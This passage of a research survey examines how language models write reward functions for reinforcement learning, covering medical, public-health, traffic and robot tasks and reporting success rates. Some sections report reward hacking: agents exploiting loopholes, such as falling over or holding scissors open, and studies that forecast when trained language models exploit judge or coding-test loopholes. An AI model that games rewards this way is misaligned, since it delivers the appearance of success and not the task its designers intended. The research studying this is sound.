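| Objective | One-pass, realistic | EARS, realistic | One-pass, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, health | .27 | .85 | .21 | .84 |
| Insulin, cost | .79 | .89 | .84 | .95 |
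| Pandemic, no political penalty | .68 | .74 | .58 | .71 |
| Traffic, speed, distance and comfort | .27 | about 0 | .17 | .20 |
| Traffic, average speed only | .94 | .95 | 1.00 | .97 |

On the sixth objective, the pandemic with the political penalty, EARS scored .32 with the detailed description.

The insulin health scores are the most informative. Gemini 3 had the same description in both cases, but it scored .27 when it wrote the reward formula in one pass and .85 when it chose features and compared outcomes. So the description held most of the necessary information, and Gemini 3 was much better at using it to judge outcomes than at turning it into a formula.

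EARS changes both how Gemini 3 picks the features and how it sets the weights, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The features clearly matter. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the conversation and used the simulator's raw variables as features, with preferences from the ground-truth formula, the score fell from .74 to .44 on the insulin health objective and from .71 to .07 on the cost objective. Many of the raw variables have nothing to do with any goal, and the program wasted questions on them.

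The comparisons can also be wrong. On the pandemic objective with the political penalty, EARS scored .73 when the ground-truth formula supplied the preferences and .32 when Gemini 3 supplied them from the detailed description. This suggests the features were adequate and Gemini 3's judgements lowered the score. The .73 is probably somewhat inflated, however. The ground-truth formula can't score imagined trajectories directly, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for the final test.

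When both had the realistic description, EARS did worse than direct prompting on the traffic objective that combines speed, distance and comfort. That description defines the goal as a "sweet spot" between fast traffic, smooth driving and safe gaps, which gives little help in choosing between two lists of totals. The ground-truth formula also sets all its other terms to 0 after a collision, which a weighted sum of separate features can't easily reproduce.

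Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on any of these rewards because they considered it too computationally demanding in simulators with such long episodes. They also argue that comparing whole rankings measures alignment more directly. But the 500 test trajectories came from agents learning under the ground-truth reward. An agent trained on one of Gemini 3's rewards might discover behaviour unlike anything in that set, as usually happens in reward hacking. A score of .85 therefore means that the reward ranks familiar behaviour well, but is much weaker evidence of how an agent trained on it would behave.

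The ground truths are also formulas that people wrote, and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that such formulas are often only proxies for what people want. No human compared any imagined trajectories, so it is still unknown whether a doctor, for example, could choose sensibly between two lists of totals when one may be impossible in a real patient.

### Requests that name several groups

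Some trade-offs are between people. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers can also call some of them each week to keep them listening, but there are far too many to call them all. ARMMAN has used a planning system, SAHELI, to choose whom to call. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports that the system improved listening and, in long-term studies, health behaviour.

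The planner treats each mother as a process with two states: s = 1 if she is engaged with the messages and s = 0 if she isn't. Her state can change whether or not anyone calls her. This kind of model is called a *restless multi-armed bandit*. The default reward is s, so every mother counts equally unless someone changes the reward to favour a group.

In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024), Behari, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro write reward functions from requests in English. They tested 16 requests in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers, and measured each policy with a human-written reward for the same request. On a scale where calling mothers at random scores 0 and a policy trained on the human-written reward scores 1, the default reward averaged 0.57. Gemini Pro's one-pass rewards averaged 0.87, and a short search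 loop raised this to 0.93. Because the human-written reward sets the standard, the test can't show whether Gemini Pro's version would have served the mothers better.

Gemini Pro could identify the right feature and still weight it very differently from a human. For a request to favour older mothers, the human-written reward was 0.1s + 2s × (oldest age group), where s is 1 for an engaged mother. An engaged mother in the oldest group therefore counted 21 times as much as any other engaged mother (2.1 against 0.1). Gemini Pro's one-pass reward was 0.6s + 0.4s × (oldest age group), which gives a ratio of only 1.7 to 1. The search loop moved the weights even further from the human ones, to s + 0.2s × (oldest age group), a ratio of 1.2 to 1.

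Such errors probably matter less here than in the insulin task. The planner uses the reward to decide who gets a limited number of calls, so a wrong weight can do harm only if it changes who gets a call.

Vague requests also caused trouble with choosing features. For mothers who are "technically challenged", the human-written reward counted only those who relied on their husband's or family's phone. One of Gemini Pro's versions also counted mothers who couldn't read or who took calls in the evening. On average, only about 4% of the features in its one-pass rewards for this request matched the human choice, compared with 97% for the clearest request. The person making the request might still have agreed with some of its guesses.

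Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, found something similar with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model they trained to write these rewards in one pass. When asked to prefer both young and elderly mothers, the model wrote rewards that also gave points for low education, which the request didn't mention.

A request that names two groups can go wrong even when both features are clear, as Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, in *Balancing Act*, show with a small example. Suppose a health worker asks the system to prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers. Let L be 1 for a mother with a low income and O be 1 for an older mother. Two reward functions fit the request:

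- r = s × L × O counts only mothers who are both poor and older.
- r = s × L + s × O counts a mother in either group once and a mother in both groups twice.

The first function gives a poor young mother no priority, while the second gives her some. They differ because "and" can be read in two ways, and the health worker may never notice that the language model had to choose one reading. Even under the second function, the groups compete for the same calls, so the result can strongly favour one group.

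Verma and colleagues tested 12 such two-group requests with Gemini Pro, in simulations with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. The mothers' features and their behaviour without a call came from ARMMAN's data, but the effects of the calls were synthetic. The full version of *Balancing Act* (2024) compares each group's engagement with its level under the default reward. With one-pass rewards, the two groups' changes added up to −0.9% on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. The group that did worse lost 7.3%, so the other gained about 6.4%. A request to help two groups therefore typically helped one at the expense of the other.

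The search loop from the Decision-Language Model raised the combined change to +6.2%, but the worse-off group still lost 5.3%. In that loop, Gemini Pro picks the best candidate after seeing simulated results. In Verma and colleagues' system, Gemini Pro generates 20 candidates, and a program simulates each one and scores it separately for each part of the request. The winner is then picked by a rule the user chooses instead of by Gemini Pro. A *utilitarian* rule picks the candidate with the highest total score, and an *egalitarian* rule picks the one whose lowest score is highest.

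The utilitarian rule produced a combined change of +21.5% and a gain of 2.2% for the worse-off group. The egalitarian rule produced a combined change about half as large, +11.5%, and a gain of 2.1% for the worse-off group. It therefore didn't help that group any more on average, although Verma and colleagues note that it tended to choose more balanced rewards in individual cases.

Favouring one group can also harm people not named in the request. When the request was to prioritise low-income mothers, highly educated mothers became less engaged, because income and education are correlated. Verma and colleagues added a sentence to the Decision-Language Model's prompt asking for no such side effects, but the combined gain for the groups named in the requests fell from 6.8% to roughly zero, and the side effects hardly changed. When they had the program score each candidate reward's side effects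 and use those scores in its selection, the gain was 15.4%, and the side effects were about two-thirds smaller than when it selected for the named groups alone.

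## Predicting the behaviour a reward will produce

A reward function can measure the right things and weight them reasonably, and still train an agent to do something its designer didn't want. Noticing this before training takes *foresight*, which means predicting how an agent trained on a given reward will behave.

### A robot that learns to fall

Suppose a two-legged robot is meant to stay upright for 100 time steps. The reward function subtracts 0.1 per step for energy use and 5 for a fall, which ends the episode. The agent learns to fall, even though the penalty for falling equals the energy penalty for 50 steps. Without discounting, the total penalty is 100 × 0.1 = 10 for staying upright for the whole episode, but only 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 for falling on the first step.

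To predict this, the designer has to know how the environment responds to the robot's actions. If a fall didn't end the episode, the robot would lie on the floor and keep losing 0.1 per step. The total penalty for falling would then be 15, and standing would be better. The reward code is identical in both cases because the rule for ending the episode is part of the simulator.

The designer also has to add up the rewards over the whole episode. With a discount factor γ, standing costs

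0.1 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ),

which is 6.3 for γ = 0.99 and 2.0 for γ = 0.95. Falling at once still costs 5.1. So the best policy is to fall at 0.99 and to stand at 0.95, and someone who changes this one training setting reverses the behaviour without touching the reward.

Finally, the designer has to know which policy the learning algorithm will find. Suppose the penalty for falling goes up to 20, again without discounting. Standing for 100 steps still gives a total reward of −10, so it is now the best policy. But an untrained robot falls every time, say between steps 10 and 30. Falling at step 10 gives a total of −21 and falling at step 30 gives −23, so in the robot's experience, falling sooner is better. It may well learn to fall sooner and never discover that standing for all 100 steps gives a higher total. Adding a reward of 0.2 for every upright step would fix this, because each extra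 step would then raise the total by 0.1.

### No direct test so far

There seems to be no published study in which a language model predicts from a reward function how an agent will behave, and researchers then train the agent to check. Researchers who have already trained agents on dozens of generated rewards could run this experiment with little extra work. They could show a model two of the reward functions and ask which one led to the higher success rate.

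The scores for direct prompting with detailed goals don't fill this gap, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no agents.

*Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. In it, models such as GPT-4o predicted an agent's behaviour from a record of what it had done so far. They succeeded only partly, and did worse when the state had many dimensions or the actions were continuous. Their assumptions about the best behaviour also influenced their predictions, which sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. A model influenced in this way might predict that the robot above will try to stand. The models tested are now old, and they worked from a record of behaviour rather than a reward function.

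There is also indirect evidence that language models are poor at predicting what behaviour a reward will produce. Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average reward function in their experiments failed, so users needed several runs to get a good one. A model that could predict the resulting behaviour well would be unlikely to write a reward that was going to fail. But a prompt for reward code doesn't ask for a prediction, so the model may have had some predictive ability that it didn't use.

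### How well models predict an environment's response

Researchers have tested the parts of foresight separately. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of the environment's response, where the environment is a person. It used data from four studies of health apps, three for people preparing to quit smoking and one for mental well-being. In one of the studies, the app decides whether a smoker gets feedback from a human. The state is how important the smoker thinks it is to prepare for quitting, how confident they are and how much they would like feedback. The reward is the effort they then put into an activity, on a scale from −1 to 1.

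Albers and colleagues prompted five open-weight models, including Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to imagine being a user in a given state and predict the reward and the next state. Human raters made the same predictions. The error was the mean absolute difference between the predictions and the real data. For example, if users in some state averaged an effort of 0.2 after feedback and a model's predictions averaged 0.5, the error for that case would be 0.3.

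The results varied a lot between studies:

- **Human feedback for smokers.** Almost all models had smaller errors than simple guesses, such as predicting the average reward every time. Several also beat the human raters, on both rewards and state changes.
- **Persuasive messages for smokers.** Only one model beat the simple guesses. The human raters did worse than the simple guesses too.
- **Activities for smokers.** No model matched the human raters on state changes.
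- **Challenges for mental well-being.** Llama-3.3-70B, usually among the best models, predicted rewards better than the human raters. On state changes, its error was larger than every comparison except the assumption that people never change.

In all four studies, 40 to 200 real observations per action were enough to give smaller errors than any model or the human raters. Generating more than about 200 predictions per action hardly reduced the error, so the remaining error was mostly bias that averaging couldn't remove.

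The weak results on predicting state changes matter more here than the good results on predicting rewards, because whoever writes a reward function already knows the reward for each state but has to predict which states the agent will reach. Small errors in those predictions can build up. If a model predicts each next state correctly 90% of the time, it gets 20 in a row right only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

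Adding five or ten real observations to the prompt clearly improved Llama-3.3-70B's predictions of state changes in two of the three studies where Albers and colleagues tried it, and slightly improved them in the third. Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. Albers and colleagues doubt that newer models would do much better, because the best ones already matched human raters, but the raters' own predictions were far from the real data, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. People may also be harder to predict than a simulated robot, so these errors are weak evidence of how well models predict physical behaviour.

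### How well models plan for a given reward

Working out which behaviour earns the most reward is a planning problem, and recent language models are often good at it. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the code of a reward function and a description of the states and actions, but not the rules for how actions change the state. The model wrote ten policies as Python programs. A script ran all ten in the environment and returned the best one to the model with its results, and the model wrote ten more.

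These policies matched or beat the best standard learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments. In 11 of the 19, they needed less than a tenth as much experience. They lost on three walking or hopping robots and a balancing pole, all in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the policy sets the turning force at each joint. Gemini 3 did much better with a robot arm whose actions were movements of the gripper, which are easier to describe in words.

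Some of this success might come from memory. For one standard maze, Gemini 3 reproduced the map from the public documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the map with a new one. They also generated five random grid worlds in which some cells block the agent, send it back to the start or end the episode, and they did not tell Gemini 3 which cells did what. Gemini 3 wrote programs that estimate what the cells do from experience and then plan a route with a textbook algorithm.

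Gemini 3 and the standard algorithms failed to solve the same two of the five grids. In those grids, reaching the goal gives a reward only if the agent has first visited two special cells in the right order. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill added this rule to the description, Gemini 3 wrote a policy that followed it. So Gemini 3 could plan well enough in this case, but the original description had left out the rule.

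The ability to plan should help a model notice that falling is penalised less than standing, but it is unclear how far this applies when the model writes a reward in one pass, without feedback. Gemini 3 had ten attempts per round to get its plan right, and usually several rounds of feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill report that five attempts per round led to worse final policies than ten.

The best policy for a reward may also differ from the one a learning algorithm finds. In both the insulin and traffic simulators, Gemini 3's policies earned clearly more reward than those PPO had found by the end of training, so they would have been wrong as forecasts of what PPO would learn. Such policies could still help check a draft reward. If Gemini 3 can write a policy that scores well by falling over, the reward has a loophole, whether or not PPO would find it.

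Gemini 3 had trouble writing one-pass rewards from descriptions in these same simulators, which suggests that the difficulty was in stating the goal rather than in planning for it.

### Forecasting what a learner will find

The methods that do forecast the outcome of training rely on measurements. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models trained with another language model judging their answers. For each known loophole, they multiplied how often the untrained model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The loophole with the highest product was the first exploited in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first loophole in only 6.

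The robot that never stands long enough to benefit is another example of this, because a learner can only respond to rewards it receives. A designer can learn from the reward function which behaviours earn reward, the equivalent of the judge's acceptance rate, but not how often the untrained agent does each one. Lyu and colleagues planted the loophole answers in the models' earlier training at controlled rates, so predictions may be less accurate in ordinary training.

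*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of reward hacking in coding tasks didn't by itself determine when hacking would take over, and that the timing varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. It therefore fits a simulator to a few smaller training runs and predicts a range of timings. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) approximates the policy that a new reward would produce by combining policies already trained on other rewards, which works in theory when the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones. A language model that reads only a task description and some code has neither the training runs nor the trained policies that these methods use.

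### A causal graph from 4,200 training runs

*Causal Reward World Models*, from June 2026, describes a way to give a language model such information before it writes a reward. The researchers used 20 tasks in which a pair of simulated robot hands manipulates objects. They built a *causal graph*, a network of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, from 14 of the tasks and kept six for testing. The procedure has four steps:

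1. **Collect results.** Two search loops, Eureka and URDP, supplied about 140 reward functions made of components such as distance to the target and contact force. The researchers trained agents on each one with 30 different sets of weights, 4,200 runs in all. They recorded each agent's final score and the movements along the way.
2. **Draft the graph.** A model specialised in causal discovery estimated from the weights and scores how strongly each component affects the others and success.
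3. **Correct the draft.** Some effects exist only briefly, such as those of a ball touching a hand. A second program therefore fits the recorded movements with links of strength m × (1 + c), where m is fixed and c depends on the situation, and keeps only m. In a catching task, this removed a mistaken term for the ball's velocity and added a missing one for hard impacts.
4. **Write the reward.** The language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gets the strong links as a list, together with the task description and the available variables. The prompt requires it to give a weight of 0 to any component without a path to the score.

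With the graph, DeepSeek-V3.2's rewards led to an average success rate of 0.85 on the six unseen tasks, with no feedback from those tasks. The success rate was 0.87 on lifting a pot and 0.88 on pouring from a kettle, while one-pass rewards from the same model without the graph led to rates close to zero. The graph-guided rewards also beat Eureka on lifting the pot and on throwing two objects between the hands, although Eureka had four rounds of search. They roughly matched URDP, which needed up to three rounds on those two tasks.

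DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 16 candidates per task both with and without the graph. If the success rates are for the best of the 16, a user who asks for a single reward should expect a lower rate. The 4,200 runs took about 50 hours on eight GPUs, and one round of search takes about an hour on the same hardware. Four rounds of Eureka would take about four hours per task, so the graph makes up for the time spent on the runs after about a dozen new tasks, not counting the work of collecting the components.

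### Was missing causal knowledge the fault?

*Causal Reward World Models* attributes the failures of unguided rewards to confusing things that merely sound related to a task with things that cause success. Its main evidence is a comparison of different graphs, all used with the same procedure for writing rewards:

| Graph given to the language model | Average success on six unseen tasks |
|---|---|
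| Full graph | 0.85 |
| First draft used as a rigid constraint | 0.38 |
| No first draft, only recorded movements | 0.36 |
| No adjustment for brief effects | 0.35 |
| Graph guessed by the language model | 0.09 |

The graph clearly matters, and DeepSeek-V3.2 couldn't produce a good one from the task description. But the 0.09 is partly due to the prompt, which makes the model delete any term missing from its own graph. These can include useful terms that the model would have written in an ordinary draft.

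The graph also contains information beyond physics, because its links to the score come from thousands of trained agents and so reflect which components helped this particular learning algorithm succeed. When the researchers left out the draft based on those scores, average success fell to 0.36. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of estimating a graph from movements alone, but DeepSeek-V3.2 may simply have benefited from knowing how earlier training runs had turned out. The other two incomplete graphs also did badly, so the scores weren't sufficient by themselves either.

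The paper's examples point to different faults. In a task where the hands have to open a pair of scissors, an unguided reward function gave reward whenever the scissors were open, so the agent held them slightly open and collected reward on every step. How far the scissors are open is relevant to the task, so this looks more like a failure to add up rewards over the episode. In the pot-lifting task, a reward for lifting speed gave such a noisy signal that the agent learned almost nothing, which is a failure to predict how the agent would learn. This second kind of failure was more common. Across all 20 tasks, 21.2% of Eureka's rewards left both reward and success near zero, while 10.4% let the agent earn high reward without doing the task.

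Other unguided rewards often failed to tell success from failure even in recorded attempts, a flaw that better foresight about training would not fix. A person steered a real robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, and the recordings were used to check how often a reward function scored a success above a failure. Guessing would give 50%. The unguided rewards scored 62.5% for picking up a cube, 47.9% for lifting a pot and 51.3% for opening scissors, while the graph-guided ones scored between 94% and 100%.

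The best evidence that the graph holds general knowledge is that it also worked for a different kind of robot in a different physics engine. A version built from two-handed training runs on all 20 tasks guided rewards for single robot arms, with success rates of 0.64 for picking up a cube, 0.80 for turning a tap and 0.89 for opening a cabinet. The two-handed results would be of little use there unless they reflected something about handling objects in general.

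Extra knowledge also helps with related predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models rank possible AI experiments by their likely results. Adding research knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. But the form of the help matters, because in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents with access to a simulator often hesitated, over-analysed or misread the results. A short list of links with an instruction to delete everything else leaves much less room for these problems. To separate the effect of the causal knowledge from that of the training results, someone would have to give DeepSeek-V3.2 the scores from the 4,200 runs as a plain table and see how much of the 0.85 remains.

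## One-pass rewards against hand-engineered rewards in grid and robot tasks

Wang and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison, training agents on one-pass and hand-engineered rewards for the same 13 tasks. Agents did about equally well with either kind of reward on most tasks, but the one-pass rewards were far less reliable on a few.

### Thirteen tasks, ten seeds

Nine of the tasks are MiniGrid puzzles, such as fetching a key to open a door or crossing a gap in a strip of lava. The other four use MuJoCo, the physics simulator. In Reacher and FetchReach an arm has to touch a target, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper a robot has to move forward. Wang and colleagues compared five conditions:

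- **No shaping.** The agent gets only the environment's own reward.
- **One-pass.** Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function from the basic prompt.
- **Hand-crafted.** People wrote the reward function and tuned the size of its bonuses.
- **Refined.** Haiku revises its function after short training runs.
- **RND** (random network distillation). The agent gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, whatever the task.

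All the agents trained with PPO, for 3,000 episodes in MiniGrid and FetchReach and 1,000 in the other three tasks. Most conditions had ten runs, each with a different *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. In the one-pass condition, Haiku also wrote a new reward function for each seed.

The MiniGrid functions can pass on the environment's own reward for reaching the goal, so those nine tasks mainly test who writes better hints rather than who states the goal better.

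The table gives the average over the last 100 training episodes, with the standard deviation across seeds. The figures are success rates in percent, except for HalfCheetah and Hopper, where they are returns.

| Task | One-pass | Hand-crafted | No shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 2.3 ± 1.1 |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 29.2 ± 17.8 | 11.7 ± 5.3 |
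| LavaGap | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 63.1 ± 15.6 | 64.4 ± 23.7 |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8 ± 7.8 | 18.9 ± 5.2 | 0.1 ± 0.3 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.7 ± 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| FourRooms | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 17.7 ± 2.9 | 27.2 ± 4.2 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 7.4 ± 5.0 | 6.5 ± 3.1 | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Reacher | 77.0 ± 4.1 | 75.4 ± 6.6 | 65.0 ± 7.6 |
| FetchReach | 7.5 ± 2.6 | 8.0 ± 3.4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 |
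| HalfCheetah (return) | 2,190 ± 405 | 2,287 ± 497 | 1,864 ± 749 |
| Hopper (return) | 485 ± 101 | 462 ± 163 | 453 ± 104 |

The hand-crafted reward has the higher average on seven tasks and the one-pass reward on six. The hand-crafted reward leads by 42 points on DoorKey-8×8, 25 on LavaGap and 15 on DoorKey-5×5, while the one-pass reward never leads by more than about 2 points of success rate.

Wang and colleagues tested 12 comparisons for significance, but none was between one-pass and hand-crafted rewards. A rough calculation from the standard deviations gives standard errors of about 15 points for the DoorKey-8×8 gap, 8 for LavaGap and 13 for KeyCorridor. So the first two gaps are probably real, but the 2-point gap on KeyCorridor could easily be noise.

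Adding a shaped reward can also hurt performance. PPO solved DoorKey-5×5 and did fairly well on LavaGap without shaping, and Haiku's reward functions lowered the success rate on both. On FourRooms, both kinds of shaped reward did worse than none. That task only requires finding the goal, so there may be no useful milestones to reward. It seems worth trying the sparse reward first.

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, "no shaping" means the simulator's default reward, which is dense and also written by people. Neither Haiku's reward nor the hand-crafted one clearly beat it. On Hopper, 600 more episodes with the default reward raised the return from 453 to 882, a much bigger improvement than any change of reward produced.

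### Functions that work and functions that fail

Most of Haiku's reward functions for DoorKey-8×8 must have worked almost perfectly or hardly at all, so the average success rate of 58.3% doesn't describe a typical run. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 47.3, close to the maximum of about 52 for that average when success rates are limited to between 0% and 100%. Six runs at 100% and four at 0% would give 51.6, while ten agents that each succeeded about 58% of the time would give only about 5, from chance over 100 episodes. One function that failed gave 0.02 for every step forward, and its agent walked in circles.

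The hand-crafted reward has a deviation of zero on this task, but comparing that with Haiku's deviation is a little unfair. The hand-crafted reward appears to be one finished function that PPO used ten times, whereas Haiku's result covers ten different drafts. Results from ten engineers' untested drafts would have varied too. In Booth and colleagues' grid-world study, about half the people ended with a faulty reward even after trying several.

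### Is it the draft or the training run?

When a run fails, the user needs to know whether to blame the reward function or bad luck in training. Let J be the success rate of a trained agent and f the reward function it trained on. The variance of J then splits into two parts:

Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

The first part measures how much average performance differs between functions, and the second measures how much results differ when training is repeated on the same function.

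Wang and colleagues first changed one thing at a time on DoorKey-8×8. When they trained on a single function with ten seeds, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. When they kept one seed and used ten functions, it was 47.5. They then took five functions and five seeds on each of four tasks, trained all 25 combinations, and estimated how much of the variance came from each source:

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
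|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a function works with some seeds and not with others.

The 95% interval for the 96% share runs from 66% to 100%, which is wide because the estimate is based on only five functions. The intervals for the other tasks are so wide that they can hardly be used to rank the sources. For KeyCorridor, the interval for the function's share runs from 0% to 90%.

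A single DoorKey-8×8 reward function written by Haiku thus has roughly a six in ten chance of working. One training run is enough to tell whether it works, so training again on a function that failed is almost certainly a waste of time. Longer training doesn't help either, as the average was 57.9% with 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000. On KeyCorridor, a single failure is weaker evidence against the function, and the longer training raised the average from 31.2% to 54.8%.

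These shares describe one model with one prompt. They would mean little for a model whose reward functions all work, because there would be hardly any variance to divide.

### A fuller prompt and larger models

One-pass rewards did much better when Wang and colleagues used the complete description of the interface and larger models. The new prompt also contained advice on reward design, such as using one-time bonuses and keeping them smaller than the reward for success. The tasks, the seeds and the learning algorithm were the same as before, so we can set the results beside the earlier ones:

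| Writer | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 |
| Haiku 4.5, full prompt | 79.2 ± 41.8 | 52.1 ± 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, full prompt | 91.1 ± 28.1 | 84.2 ± 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full prompt | 99.5 ± 1.6 | 62.7 ± 39.9 |
| Hand-crafted | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |

Opus 5's first-draft reward functions beat the hand-crafted reward on KeyCorridor by 55 points, far more than chance would explain. DeepSeek's drafts matched the hand-crafted reward on DoorKey-8×8. With ten runs, Haiku's gains from the fuller prompt are too uncertain to be strong evidence that the prompt helped.

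A high average can still include a bad draft. For example, nine runs at 100% and one at 11% would give exactly Opus 5's figures on DoorKey-8×8. No model was best on both tasks, so a user can't avoid this problem just by choosing the right model.

### GPT-4 against the benchmarks' own rewards in 2023

The first large comparison on robot tasks, *Text2Reward*, was more favourable to one-pass rewards. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) write rewards without feedback from training for ten tasks from Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill2, two collections of simulated manipulation tasks. They compared these with the benchmarks' expert rewards. GPT-4's rewards led to similar or better results in 13 of the 17 tasks, including four with better results.

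Xie and colleagues published the results for these tasks as learning curves, without a table of numbers. The table in this report lists the four wins and two tasks that were difficult for GPT-4. "Plain" means a prompt without an example, and "example" means a prompt that included an expert reward for a different task.

| Task | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open (Meta-World) | Plain | Higher success rate than the expert reward |
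| Handle Press (Meta-World) | Plain | Faster learning than with the expert reward |
| Pick Cube (ManiSkill2) | Example | Higher success rate than the expert reward |
| Open Cabinet Door (ManiSkill2) | Example | Faster learning than with the expert reward |
| Push Chair (ManiSkill2) | Both | Solved only with the example |
| Stack Cube (ManiSkill2) | Both | Not solved reliably with either prompt |

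Two of the four wins look less impressive given the reward code. For the cabinet door, GPT-4 left out the expert's final stage, in which the robot steadies the door, so the agent had less to learn and learned faster.

For Pick Cube, GPT-4's reward function has almost the same structure as the expert's but different weights. The expert's function gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, while GPT-4's gives 2.25 and 0.25. For Lift Cube, the expert's function uses 2.25 and 0.25, and GPT-4's uses 5 and 1. GPT-4 probably copied both pairs from the example in its prompt, though Xie and colleagues take the different weights in Pick Cube as a sign that language models can tune weights.

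GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements of the Hopper and Ant robots, including flips and leg-waving. Xie and colleagues judged from videos that the agents succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts. No expert rewards existed for these movements, so GPT-4's one-pass rewards could not be compared with hand-engineered ones.

Each learning curve averages five training seeds, apparently all with the same reward function. If so, the narrow bands around the curves show that training with that function was repeatable, but another draft of the function could still have failed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives reason to suspect this, because its eight drafts for a button-pressing task, also from Meta-World, were very uneven.

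Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reran the *Text2Reward* method without human feedback on 12 tasks from the same two benchmarks. With a GPT-4 version from November 2023, 48% of the one-pass functions failed to run, compared with 13% in the original study. Most of the errors were easy to catch, but the difference shows that results can carry over poorly between versions of a model and prompt.

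Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the experts' reward terms and had it choose only the weights. The resulting rewards did about as well as the experts', so GPT-4's main difficulty in these tasks was probably finding the right terms. The insulin and pandemic tasks differ because they are mainly about trade-offs between terms.

True one-pass conditions are still rare in newer robot studies. *Causal Reward World Models* includes one, in which DeepSeek-V3.2's unguided rewards almost always failed at two-handed lifting and pouring. Success at pressing handles and opening drawers therefore doesn't extend to every robot task. *medR* (2026) also includes a one-pass condition, but for hospital treatment.

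### Were the hand-engineered rewards any good?

A language model's reward can beat an expert's because the expert's was poor, as was probably the case on KeyCorridor. Wang and colleagues describe the hand-crafted reward's bonuses as tuned, but they don't say how many versions anyone tried. With the same learning algorithm, Opus 5's one-pass reward reached 84%, compared with 29% for the hand-crafted reward, so a much better reward was achievable. But on DoorKey-8×8, the hand-crafted reward left no room for improvement.

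Their experiment with RND shows how much tuning can matter. RND succeeded in 13% of episodes on DoorKey-5×5 when its bonus had a weight of 0.1, and in 100% when the weight was 0.01. If they had tried only the first weight, RND would have looked useless, and a hand-crafted reward could be misjudged in the same way.

*Text2Reward* has the opposite bias. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm's settings to get the best results from the expert rewards, then used the same settings for GPT-4's rewards. A reward that works with one set of settings can fail with another, so GPT-4's rewards probably performed worse than they could have, and the 13 out of 17 may be an underestimate.

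A benchmark's expert reward can also be a bad measure of success. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two hand-scripted policies that make a simulated humanoid hop backwards or rock in place score about as well on the benchmark's walking and crawling rewards as the best trained agents. Matching an expert on such a score is weak evidence of success, so success rates, as used in MiniGrid and Meta-World, are a safer measure.

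### Had the models seen the answers?

All these benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may include them. This could help the model write a reward that fits how the environment works, or reproduce one that someone else wrote for that environment.

Wang and colleagues say they can't tell whether their models had seen MiniGrid's descriptions or code. MiniGrid has no official shaped reward to copy, but HalfCheetah and Hopper have public default rewards, and a model could do reasonably well on those tasks by writing something similar.

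The code in *Text2Reward* contains a more suspicious case. GPT-4's Push Chair function, written with an example, shares three terms and their constants with the expert's reward. Both multiply the chair's tilt by 0.2 and the size of the robot's action by 0.000001, and both add 2·exp(−10v) when the chair is near its target, where v is the chair's speed. Xie and colleagues had removed the expert code for Push Chair from the pool of examples. A related task could have supplied some of the constants, but none of the other six seems likely to involve a tilting chair. GPT-4 may well have remembered an earlier public version of the expert's code.

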